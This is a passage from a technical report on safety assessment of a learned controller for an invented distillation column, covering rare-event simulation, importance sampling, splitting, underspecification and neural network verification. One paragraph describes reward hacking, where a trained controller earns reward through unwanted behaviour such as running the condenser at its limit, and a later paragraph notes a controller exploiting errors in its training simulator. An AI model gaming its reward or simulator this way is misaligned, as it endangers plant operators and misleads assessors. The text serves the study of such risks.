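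Worst cases can also be too pessimistic to use. For this reason, Bishop and colleagues consider their first formula unlikely to be of practical interest without trial results. Salako and Muhammad (2025) discuss cases where the method gives no chance of future success to a program that has handled most of its past demands correctly. They call the reaction that this is too conservative "misguided", because the result shows what the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out.

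They are right about the logic, but an owner can't do much with an answer of zero. The answer becomes useful when it identifies the missing belief, so that someone can look for evidence to support that belief. Finding such evidence may not be enough to support the claim. In the vehicle study, adding a minimum for each failure type reduced the requirement from infinitely many decisions to 10¹³, which is still impractical for most systems.

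The name "conservative" can also be too reassuring. A CBI result is the worst case only for the beliefs, data and statistical model that went into it. The coarse vehicle records produced a worst case a thousand times too optimistic, and an analysis that assumes independent trials can be badly wrong if the trials are correlated.

The objection to θ itself is most serious for learned controllers. Salako and Zhao say that software for autonomous vehicles cannot be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. The same is probably true of the invented controller. An assessor can assume a very low failure rate instead of perfection, which adds little to the operating time required in the simplest calculation. An assessor who is 50% confident that the controller causes no excursions needs 29.4 clean plant-years to reach 95% confidence in the target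 of 0.1 a year. An assessor who is instead 50% confident in a rate of at most 0.01 a year needs 32.7.

The 50% is hard to justify. An analyst can point to a proof and a line-by-line review for the trip's short program, but no comparable evidence yet supports a claim of one excursion in a century for a trained network. Without the possibility of perfection, the argument also loses its protection against correlated results. The column's pressure depends on moves the controller made an hour earlier, so an assessor can't rule out clustering. If clustering has any probability, the worst-case confidence in an imperfect controller eventually falls as its clean record grows.

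## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator can run the invented column much faster than real time, so an owner who can't wait 30 plant-years for evidence about the controller can simulate them. Suppose each run covers one week and takes ten seconds. Thirty years then take 1,560 runs, or just over four hours on one processor. If the simulator is accurate, simply repeating runs is enough to check the controller's target of 0.1 excursions a year.

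Some events matter at much lower frequencies. The trip acts at 6 bar, but its valve takes time to close. If the learned controller opened the steam valve fully while the condenser was losing capacity, the pressure might pass the vessel's design limit of 8 bar before the trip had stopped the steam. Such an overshoot could happen even with a trip in perfect condition, so better proof tests would not prevent it. Overshoots have to be rarer than the column's tolerable accident frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per week.

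### The cost of plain simulation

In plain random simulation, also called Monte Carlo, the computer draws weather, feed changes and equipment faults as often as they occur in the plant, runs the column, and counts the failures. With N runs and a failure probability of p, the relative variance of the estimate is

(1 − p)/(pN),

as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) sets out. A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, so N has to be about 100/p. If the invented overshoot has a probability of 10⁻⁶ per week, the estimate takes 10⁸ runs, or 32 years on one processor.

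Bounding the probability of an overshoot takes fewer runs than estimating it. By the rule of three, about 790,000 runs without an overshoot, which take three months, show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per run. However, a controller with a true probability of 10⁻⁶ would have a 55% chance of at least one overshoot in that many runs.

Other fields have the same problem. In *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026), a structure fails with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so 256,000 runs produce fewer than four failures on average. The legged robot in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) fails about once in 2,800 simulated runs, so collecting 100 failures takes about 280,000 runs.

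### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

A developer who wants to fix a controller needs examples of its failures. An assessor also needs to know how often they happen, which is harder to establish.

*ROBOGATE* (2026), a study of robot testing, describes adaptive stress testing as using reinforcement learning to find the most likely paths to failure. On the invented column, a second program would choose the disturbances each minute, such as a change in cooling-water temperature or a sensor error. It would earn a reward for bringing the pressure closer to 8 bar and lose some for each improbable disturbance. The probabilities of independent disturbances multiply, so their logarithms add, and a penalty based on those logarithms steers the program towards the most probable failure it can find.

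The tester can search for rare failures in simulation without looking inside the controller, but has to control the disturbances, know how likely they are, and have some measure of how close a run came to failure. The search returns one path to failure, or a few. The probability of those paths is not the failure rate, because many other paths may also lead to failure. If the search finds nothing, the controller may be safe or the search may have been poor.

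Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried both tasks on programs trained by reinforcement learning. One drove a simulated car and failed if the car hit a wall. Another kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. The humanoid fell so rarely that random testing revealed little about when it would. The researchers therefore trained a predictor of failure on records of earlier versions of each program, which had failed more often. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the program from the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the program failed.

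For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the median number of runs needed to find a failure from 110,000 to 33. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more runs than the program had used in training. A simpler search, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, needed a median of about 10,000 runs. It never found a failure in one of the five humanoid programs, because that program had learned to handle all of those conditions.

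### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Let f(x) be the probability of conditions x in the plant and g(x) their probability in the simulation. A failure under those conditions counts as

w(x) = f(x)/g(x)

failures instead of one. The estimate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs.

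Suppose the invented controller overshoots only in the dangerous combination described earlier: a partly blocked condenser (1 week in 20), warm cooling water (1 in 10) and a recent feed change (1 in 50), which coincide once in 10,000 weeks if they are independent. If 1% of those weeks end in an overshoot, its probability is 10⁻⁶ per week. The tester now simulates each condition half the time, so all three coincide in one run in eight. The weight of such a run is

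10⁻⁴ ÷ (1/8) = 8 × 10⁻⁴.

In 80,000 runs, about 10,000 have all three conditions, and about 100 of those overshoot. Weighting each overshoot by 8 × 10⁻⁴ gives an estimated probability of 100 × 8 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 80,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 1,250 times as many runs to reach the same relative error.

The tester can also revise the estimate without running the simulator again. If plant records later show that the condenser is partly blocked in one week in ten, the weight of these failures doubles, and so does the estimate.

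Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, point out that even a "black-box" method requires a known input distribution that the tester can change, although the controller's internal logic can stay unknown. For the invented column, the tester has to know how often condensers block and needs a good idea of where the controller fails to decide which conditions to favour.

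Long runs are also difficult because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. The controller makes 10,080 decisions a week. If the tester altered the disturbances every minute and each step's weight typically varied by 5%, the weight of the whole run would typically vary by a factor of about 150. A few runs would then dominate the estimate. Testers usually remedy this by altering the disturbances at only a few important moments and leaving the rest at their natural probabilities.

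### Results for robots and vehicles

Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor for importance sampling. In theory, the best sampler for their problem draws each starting condition in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its chance of failure. They measured how many runs an estimate needed to fall within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time.

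In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to traffic. They trained the simulated vehicles around an autonomous car to make dangerous moves at selected moments and drive naturally otherwise. Because most of a drive is uneventful, they removed the steps without danger, over 99% of the total, from the training data. They then counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate, with a 30% error margin, on a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway.

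| Task | Plain random testing | Guided testing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one car failure (Uesato and colleagues) | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Estimate the car's failure probability | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure probability | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |
| Estimate a crash rate on a simulated highway (Feng and colleagues) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |

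The search figures are medians over five programs. Guidance helped far more with finding the humanoid's failures than with estimating their probability, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

In the highway simulation, about 1 in 300 tests with the trained traffic ended in a crash, compared with 1 in 6 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rate matched the natural one within the precision of the study, as did the rates for different types of crash. Feng and colleagues could check this because they had also run 234 million tests in natural traffic.

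They then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car's software saw. The estimates reached the 30% margin after about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where natural traffic would have required more than 20 million. These figures are the hardest in the study to verify, since nobody could run 20 million tests on a track. The simulated traffic also left out conditions such as weather, so the estimates don't include crashes that depend on them.

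### A failure region the sampler misses

Suppose the invented controller has a second flaw. In a week with none of the three conditions, a temperature reading can freeze, and the controller then opens the steam valve fully. This causes an overshoot with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per week, which raises the total to 5 × 10⁻⁶, above the limit of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶.

The tester doesn't know about the second flaw and uses the same sampler as before. Weeks with none of the three conditions make up 84% of real operation but only 12.5% of simulated runs. In 80,000 runs, the sampler has about a 5% chance of triggering the second flaw at least once. Otherwise, the tester will report a probability of 10⁻⁶, give or take 10%. This is a fifth of the true value, so a controller that should fail will pass.

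If the second flaw appears once, that run has a weight of 6.7 and raises the estimate to about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 17 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct when averaged over many repetitions of the study, but an assessor usually sees only one. If the runs miss the second region, the error bar doesn't reflect the omission, because the tester calculates it from those same runs.

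Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that a sampler can miss a failure region even in a very simple case. One normally distributed input causes failure at either extreme, and the tester centres the sampler on one of them. With a moderate number of runs, the estimate settles on the probability of that region alone, while its apparent error stays small. If the regions had probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶, the sampler would have to produce a value more than nine standard deviations from its centre to reach the second one.

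Their experiment also had two failure regions. They tested the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts a sampler to resemble the failures it has already produced. When they restricted it to a single bell-shaped distribution, it found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its estimated relative error was mostly under 5%. A sampler with two such distributions did well, but a tester would have to know that one was not enough.

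A sampler that produces more failures can still give a wrong estimate of the failure rate. In one variant of their training method, Feng and colleagues collected data with the same traffic policy they were training. The crash rate rose steadily during training, but estimates made with the finished policy were below the vehicle's real crash rate.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their sampler must have covered the important failures, because neglecting them would have made its estimates erratic. This argument is convincing for their humanoid, whose failure probability they had measured separately with 20 million ordinary runs, but it would be much less so for an event too rare to check that way. They acknowledge that their predictor is inadequate if the final program fails in ways the earlier versions did not.

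Testers can check whether a search has missed any failure regions by restarting it from very different conditions and seeing whether it finds the same failures. They can also plant a flaw in a copy of the controller, far from the known ones, and see whether the sampler finds it. Neither check proves that the search has found every region. The best protection is often an engineer who knows the plant and asks about specific faults, such as a temperature reading that stops updating.

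### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the disturbances at their natural frequencies and concentrates on runs that are already heading for trouble. Sudarshan and Seider (2024), in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, use a version called forward-flux sampling on two simulated chemical reactors under conventional control, one with a PI controller and one with a PID controller. Their purpose was to design better alarms, but the same steps could estimate the frequency of an invented overshoot:

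1. The tester chooses a measure of progress towards failure, here the column's pressure, and sets levels between the normal 4 bar and 8 bar.
2. Long ordinary runs produce crossings of the first level, and the computer saves the full state of the simulation at each crossing.
3. The computer starts many new runs from each saved state, with fresh random disturbances, and saves the state of those that reach the next level.
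4. It repeats this up to the last level and multiplies the fractions that succeeded at each stage.

If there are six stages and one run in ten succeeds at each, the overall probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. Estimating each stage's probability from 5,400 independent runs gives the product a relative error of about 10%, so 32,400 runs replace 100 million. In practice, many runs descend from the same few saved states, so they are not independent and the tester needs more of them.

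The tester doesn't need a model of the controller's reasoning, but has to save and restore the controller's entire memory along with the state of the column. The simulation also needs randomness after each restart, or every copy will run identically.

The measure of progress is usually the weakest part of splitting. Pressure works well for a gradual rise but not for the frozen temperature reading, because the pressure stays at 4 bar until the controller reacts and then passes all six levels within minutes. The tester would split runs with slightly high pressure while the dangerous runs looked normal. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes a related problem, in which common ways of ranking states are ineffective if a failure depends on the unlikely timing of events. In Arief and colleagues' experiment with two failure regions, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

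### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value methods estimate the probability of an event from less extreme ones, and may not need a single failure. Suppose the tester records the highest pressure in each of 100,000 ordinary simulated weeks on the invented column, and 100 of them exceed 5 bar. A standard result in statistics says that, under fairly general conditions, the excess over a high threshold u follows a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance of exceeding a pressure x is then

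P(u) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ),

where P(u) is the chance of exceeding the threshold, σ sets the typical size of the excess, and ξ determines how quickly the tail shrinks. At ξ = 0 the bracket becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

Here P(u) is 10⁻³. If σ is 0.4 bar and ξ is zero, the chance of exceeding 8 bar is 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per week, which is acceptable. But 100 excesses determine ξ only to within about ±0.1. At ξ = 0.1 the chance is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, almost exactly at the limit, and at ξ = −0.1 it is about 10⁻⁹. Ordinary statistical error in ξ can therefore change the estimate by a factor of several thousand.

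This method needs no knowledge of the controller, only a measurement that approaches the limit gradually. It assumes that an overshoot is a larger version of the excursions already seen. That assumption fails if a learned controller behaves well up to 5.5 bar and then opens the steam valve, and the milder weeks would give no sign of this behavior.

Power engineers can sometimes use the equations of the system instead. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) finds the most likely combination of electrical loads that would make a grid's voltage collapse. If the loads follow a normal distribution and this combination lies d standard deviations from normal operation, the first estimate of the probability of collapse is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds d. For example, a distance of 4.75 gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶. A second formula corrects for the curvature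 of the boundary between stable and unstable loads. On test grids, the estimates approached the results of plain simulation as collapse became rarer.

The calculation relies on power-flow equations, and a learned controller has no equally convenient counterpart to them. It is fast because it assumes that one point dominates the risk. If two separate points matter, the tester has to find both and add their contributions. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) notes that grid engineers can also use such points to guide importance sampling, which is efficient if the sampler and its conditions are suitable.

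### Methods with a guaranteed bound

Some researchers aim for an upper bound that holds even if the sampler misses a region. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, do this by limiting the weights. They draw a share α of the runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from ordinary conditions, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then at most

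Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

The last term accounts for failures the sampler never produced. In the invented study with two flaws, the largest weight, W, was 6.7, so the 95% bound from its 80,000 runs is about 7 × 10⁻⁴, although the estimate was usually 10⁻⁶. This bound is correct but far too high to be useful. If half the runs came from ordinary conditions, W would be 2 and the last term would be about 17/N. Reducing that term to 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ would take 4.5 million runs, nearly six times as many as the rule of three requires when no failures are observed.

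So the guarantee still requires a number of runs proportional to 1/p. The method is more useful when failures are common enough to appear in the sample. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone that broke its height limits in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. That is an improvement, but the drone's failure rate is thousands of times higher than the one that matters for the column.

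Arief and colleagues get an upper bound on the failure probability from far fewer runs by assuming that more extreme conditions are always at least as dangerous. If the column safely handles a certain blockage and water temperature, it must also handle every milder combination. They treat all conditions not cleared by this rule as failures, simplify the boundary with a neural network that can enlarge the failure region but not shrink it, and estimate the probability of the enlarged region. In a car-following simulation, they report that 1,000 runs taking 400 seconds could show whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation.

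The assumption is reasonable for many physical systems but doubtful for a learned controller. Such a controller might recognise a badly blocked condenser from its training and respond correctly, yet mistake a partial blockage for a minor loss of purity. Arief and colleagues say that their method gives no guarantee in such cases.

Another approach keeps ordinary sampling and reduces random error with a predictor that takes little compute. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) subtracts a correction whose average is zero, so the estimate stays unbiased however poor the predictor is. A failure the predictor misses must still occur in an ordinary run before it can affect the estimate. For the frozen temperature reading on the invented column, that would take 250,000 runs on average.

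### Checking the simulator

Extra runs reduce random error but not errors in the simulator. Dietrich and colleagues show this with a car that follows another. They took a set of starting conditions that should be safe if the following car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that brakes at only 3. About 0.8% of these starts ended in a collision. Simulations that assumed the higher braking figure would not have revealed these collisions, however many were run.

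An assessor of the invented column should compare the simulator with plant data near the failure, because a close match at 4 bar is weak evidence of a close match at 7. Such data can cover only a small part of the path to failure defined by the splitting levels. If the column reaches the first level in one week in ten, three years of operation contain about 16 crossings, enough for a rough check. They contain one or two crossings of the second level and probably none of the third, so the last four stages depend on the simulator alone. If the simulator underestimates the probability of each of these stages by a factor of 1.5, the final estimate is too low by a factor of about five.

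Even counts of mild excursions can show that a simulator is wrong. Suppose it predicts 1.5 excursions above 5 bar a year, and the plant has had 12 in three years. If the predicted rate were right, the chance of seeing 12 or more in that time would be only 0.2%. The simulator predicts too few excursions into the region that leads to failure, and the owner needs to find out why before using it for rarer events.

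The owner can also replay individual events. An engineer sets the simulator to the recorded state of the column an hour before a near miss, applies the same disturbances and valve moves, and compares the simulated pressure curve with the recorded one. Keeping some near misses out of the tuning data helps, since the simulator should match the ones it was tuned on. *StressDream* (2026) similarly measures how many recorded failures a learned simulator of robot arms also predicts when steered towards pessimistic outcomes. That simulator also predicts failure for some recorded successes, but these predictions need not be errors, because a risky move can succeed by luck. This kind of check is therefore better at showing that a simulator is too optimistic than that it is too pessimistic.

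Deliberate tests can supply some of the data missing from the records. With the trip active and an operator at the steam valve, engineers could reduce the cooling water slightly and measure how fast the pressure rises towards 5.5 bar. False trips show how long the valve takes to close against live steam. Nobody should take the column to 8 bar to complete the curve, but a heat balance can limit the simulator's possible error. The maximum heat the reboiler can deliver with the steam valve fully open sets a maximum rate of pressure rise. If the pressure could not climb from 6 to 8 bar at that rate before the trip's valve closed, no decision by the controller could cause an overshoot while the trip worked, and the owner would not need to estimate the probability of one. Fitting a smaller steam valve or a faster trip valve might achieve this more cheaply than simulating 100 million weeks.

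The assessment should also use a different simulator from the one the controller was trained in. A controller can learn to exploit errors in its training simulator, and the resulting behaviour would look like good performance in a test there. A second team could build its own model from the plant's design data, and any large difference between the two models' failure estimates would show where the column needs more measurements.

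## Testing a controller that was learned from data

The methods described so far treat the system under test as a box with inputs and outputs, so engineers can apply them to a learned controller as well as to a trip. Their assumptions are much harder to defend for the controller:

| Assumption | The invented trip | The invented learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can tell a right response from a wrong one | The steam valve must close at 6 bar | Many valve positions are acceptable, and a bad one may do harm only hours later |
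| Tests can cover the inputs | It reads one pressure | It reads ten measurements that vary continuously |
| Trials are independent | Testers can reset it before each demand | Each decision changes the readings behind the next one |
| Tests match real conditions | Pressure rises look much the same from year to year | Deposits, weather and new feeds change what it meets |
| The tested program is the one in service | The program stays the same for years | Its makers retrain it to save more steam |

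The lack of a specification causes trouble for almost every method. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that developers use reinforcement learning when they don't know which action suits which situation. These developers therefore can't say whether a single decision was safe, and have to judge whole sequences of decisions.

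The reward used in training is a poor substitute for a specification. A program can earn a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, endangering its load. The column's controller might learn to run the condenser at its limit, where it saves the most steam and has the least margin. The owner needs a separate safety requirement, such as keeping the pressure below 6 bar. Testers can check this requirement in every run, but a pass doesn't show that each valve move was sensible.

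The controller also has too many possible inputs to test them all. Testers could try every reading of the trip's pressure signal within minutes. But even if each of the controller's ten measurements could take only 20 values, there would be about 10¹³ combinations, and trying them all at the same speed, 320 a second, would take about 1,000 years.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Developers usually score a learned model on data they held back from training. A high score is good evidence of how the model will behave in conditions like those in the data. But the same training process can produce many models with equally good scores that behave differently in other conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a process underspecified.

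In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 on the same photographs with the same settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices during training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

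A larger classifier, trained first on a much bigger collection of images, was far more accurate on both tests. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures but more on low-contrast ones. D'Amour and colleagues also found the problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies of this model varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test.

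Underspecification differs from a mismatch that affects every copy. In an example D'Amour and colleagues cite, a skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped it classify the training photographs, so any copy trained to do well on those photographs would tend to use the marks too. With underspecification, some copies may have learned the right thing, but a tester can't tell which ones from the test score. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, likewise conclude that, without further assumptions, one can't use scores under the training conditions to select the best model for different conditions.

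Suppose the makers of the invented controller train ten copies, and all ten hold the product's purity equally well in the standard simulation. When the testers add a partly blocked condenser, seven copies reduce the steam and three increase it, which is dangerous. If the makers had trained only one copy, they would have had a 30% chance of getting a dangerous one, and they could not have detected the danger from its score in the standard simulation.

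Training several copies is therefore a useful check even if the owner will install only one. If the copies disagree in some condition, the training did not determine how to handle it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all ten could have learned the same mistake from the simulator. If the makers choose the copy that does best with a blocked condenser, they need fresh tests to estimate its failure rate, since it may have done best by chance.

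D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test for finding such differences, all of which can be used on the column. Testers can split the results by season or operating mode. They can change the conditions, for example by blocking the condenser. Or they can change one input and compare the two responses. If they raise only the pressure reading, by 0.2 bar, the controller should not add steam. This last test partly makes up for the missing specification, because testers can tell that the valve moved the wrong way without knowing its ideal position.

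The evidence for underspecification comes from classifiers and prediction models, so the size of the effect in plant controllers is unknown. Underspecification is still a reason to treat a retrained controller as a new system, even if the training data and the score did not change. How much the old controller's record counts toward the new one depends on the evidence that retraining did no harm, as calculated earlier.

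### From a safety target to a requirement on the model

Developers measure learned models by the share of inputs they get right, but a safety target limits how often something bad happens. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, connects the two for a proposed system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. To meet its safety target, the system must not miss a sign in more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

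A camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and a neural network looks for the sign in each. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six images, so seven misses cause a failure. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability m, and the images are independent, the chance of failure is

Σ C(12, k) mᵏ (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten could therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

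The images are not independent, because they show the same sign in the same light a fraction of a second apart. Pai acknowledges this and uses the formula only to set requirements, which testers must then verify with data that reflect the dependence. For example, suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images, and the network misses the other signs in 9% of images. The network's average miss rate is 9.9%, which meets the requirement for single images, but the system misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target.

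Pai also calculates that estimating the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error, takes 26,393 independent samples. Twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches would give about that many images but only 2,200 independent approaches. Even if the system confirmed every sign, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be 1.4 × 10⁻³, seven times the target. Showing directly that the system meets the target would take 15,000 approaches without a missed sign.

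The column's owner can avoid the same mistake by setting the requirement for whole upsets instead of single decisions. Suppose the column has five upsets a year, such as a sudden loss of cooling, and every excursion to 6 bar starts with one. The target of 0.1 excursions a year then allows the controller to fail in at most one upset in 50. By the rule of three, 150 upsets without an excursion would show this with 95% confidence. This holds even if the decisions within an upset depend on each other, provided the upsets themselves are independent and typical of the plant.

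### Weighting cells by the operational profile

A single failure rate for all upsets can hide a condition that the controller handles badly. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) proposes dividing the possible inputs into cells and estimating each cell's failure probability separately. If cell i accounts for a share wᵢ of real operation and the model fails on a share λᵢ of the inputs in it, the overall failure probability is

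w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ.

A later paper on the method, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), sets out four steps. The assessor divides the inputs into cells, estimates how often inputs fall in each during real operation, tests the model within each, and adds up the results, carrying the uncertainties through to the total.

In the worked example, each input is two numbers between 0 and 1, and a 250 by 250 grid divides the inputs into 62,500 cells, each small enough that every input in it should have the same correct label. An equally fine grid for the column's ten measurements would have about 10²⁴ cells, so the column's owner would have to use a few broad cells chosen by someone who knows the plant. A broad cell has no single right answer, so testers must run the controller on conditions sampled from each cell in proportion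 to how often they occur in the plant.

Suppose the testers divide the column's operation by two conditions from the earlier simulations, a partly blocked condenser and warm cooling water. They simulate independent weeks, and none has an excursion. The third cell needs a slow, detailed model of the condenser, so they complete only ten runs there:

| Cell | Share of real weeks | Clean runs | Bound on chance of an excursion per week | Contribution to excursions per year |
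|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 85.5% | 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.018 |
| One condition | 14% | 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.015 |
| Both conditions | 0.5% | 10 | 34% | 0.087 |
| Total | 100% | 12,010 | | 0.12 |

Each cell's bound has 98.3% confidence, so that all three bounds hold together at least 95% of the time. At this confidence level, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.1, but the third cell has too few runs for that approximation and requires the exact formula.

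The total exceeds the target of 0.1 excursions a year, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from a cell that covers one week in 200. Another 90,000 runs in the first cell would reduce the total only to 0.104. Another 20 runs in the third cell would reduce it to 0.066, which meets the target, if they were all clean.

Pooling all 12,010 runs would give a bound of 0.013 excursions a year, one-ninth of the total in the table. The pooled bound is wrong because, as the cells show, both conditions are present in only 0.08% of the runs but 0.5% of real weeks.

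The answer is also sensitive to the weights. The 0.5% figure assumes that the two conditions are independent. If they tended to occur together and were both present in 2% of weeks, the third cell alone would contribute 0.13 excursions a year, even with 30 clean runs.

Weights can also change after certification. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested in and those it later operates in. If the cooling water gets warmer over several summers, the owner can redo the calculation with new weights without repeating the runs. This doesn't work for a condition outside every cell, such as a feed with an extra ingredient. Pai recommends considering how long the inputs are likely to keep the same distribution. For the column, the owner could recalculate the bound every year and run new trials whenever the feed changes. Between reviews,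 a runtime monitor can check for unfamiliar conditions.

### Proving a property of a network

Trials test only a sample of the possible inputs. Because a neural network is a formula, software can sometimes prove a statement about every input in a range, which is called formal verification.

Suppose a tiny invented network controls only the steam valve. Its input x is the pressure, scaled so that 5 bar is 0 and 6 bar is 1. It has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), and it opens the valve by a fraction

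0.6 − h₁ + h₂.

The owner wants proof that the valve never opens more than 70% between 5 and 6 bar. The simplest method is to find the range of each unit separately. The first unit, h₁, lies between 0 and 1 and the second, h₂, between 0 and 0.5, so the opening is at most 0.6 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.1, or 110%. This bound is too high to prove the 70% limit because it combines the lowest value of h₁ with the highest value of h₂, which never occur together.

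Splitting the pressure range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. In the lower half, h₂ is zero, so the opening is at most 0.6. In the upper half, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so the opening is again at most 0.6. The valve therefore opens no more than 60% at any pressure between 5 and 6 bar.

Practical verifiers use tighter bounds and choose the splits automatically. Each unit that can switch on or off may double the number of cases, however, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition's test problems give an idea of what researchers attempt:

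| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The aircraft stays stable |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice follows selected rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | A slight change to a picture doesn't change its label |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to chosen pixels don't change a picture's label |

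How hard a network is to verify depends only partly on its number of parameters. Another problem in the competition includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. For VGG16, the tools examine changes to selected pictures, which is much easier than proving that the network labels every possible picture correctly. The competition's transformers, the design behind large language models, have only two or three layers and label about 60% of small test pictures correctly. Verifying the full behaviour of a modern language model would be far harder than anything in the list.

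Proof is more realistic for a controller with ten inputs and a few thousand parameters. The column's owner could try to prove, for example, that the controller never opens the steam valve further when the pressure is above 5.5 bar. The proof would cover combinations of readings that no tester had thought of. It would not show that the pressure stays below 6 bar, because that also depends on the column.

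The quadrotor problem includes the machine as well as its controller. The verifier checks a Lyapunov function, which acts like the energy of a ball rolling into a bowl. If the function's value falls at every step throughout a region, the system settles instead of escaping. However, a small neural network approximates the quadrotor's physics, so the proof applies to the real machine only if that approximation is accurate enough. A proof about the column would also depend on the accuracy of a model, as a simulation does.

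Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many tools prove results for exact arithmetic, but the controller's processor rounds every calculation. The competition's organisers now rerun each claimed counterexample in one fixed version of the software, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a limit can still depend on how a computer does the calculation. An owner who needs the valve to stay below 70% could ask for a proof at 65% to leave room for rounding.

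### Checking every allowed input

A verifier proves only the properties someone has stated. Engineers can check a controller's output for every possible input if there are few enough inputs and a complete table of right answers exists. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this for two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026). One system gives pilots instructions to turn, and the other gives instructions to climb or descend.

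The original advice comes from a table that needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight computer has 512 MB. Replacing the table with neural networks saves space but introduces errors. A Safety Net corrects them in four steps:

1. Engineers train the networks on every entry in the table.
2. They run the networks on every allowed input and compare the answers with the table.
3. They store the correct answer for each input the networks got wrong.
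4. In service, the program rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest allowed input, looks for a stored correction, and uses the network if there is none.

| | Turning advice | Climbing and descending advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Allowed inputs per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
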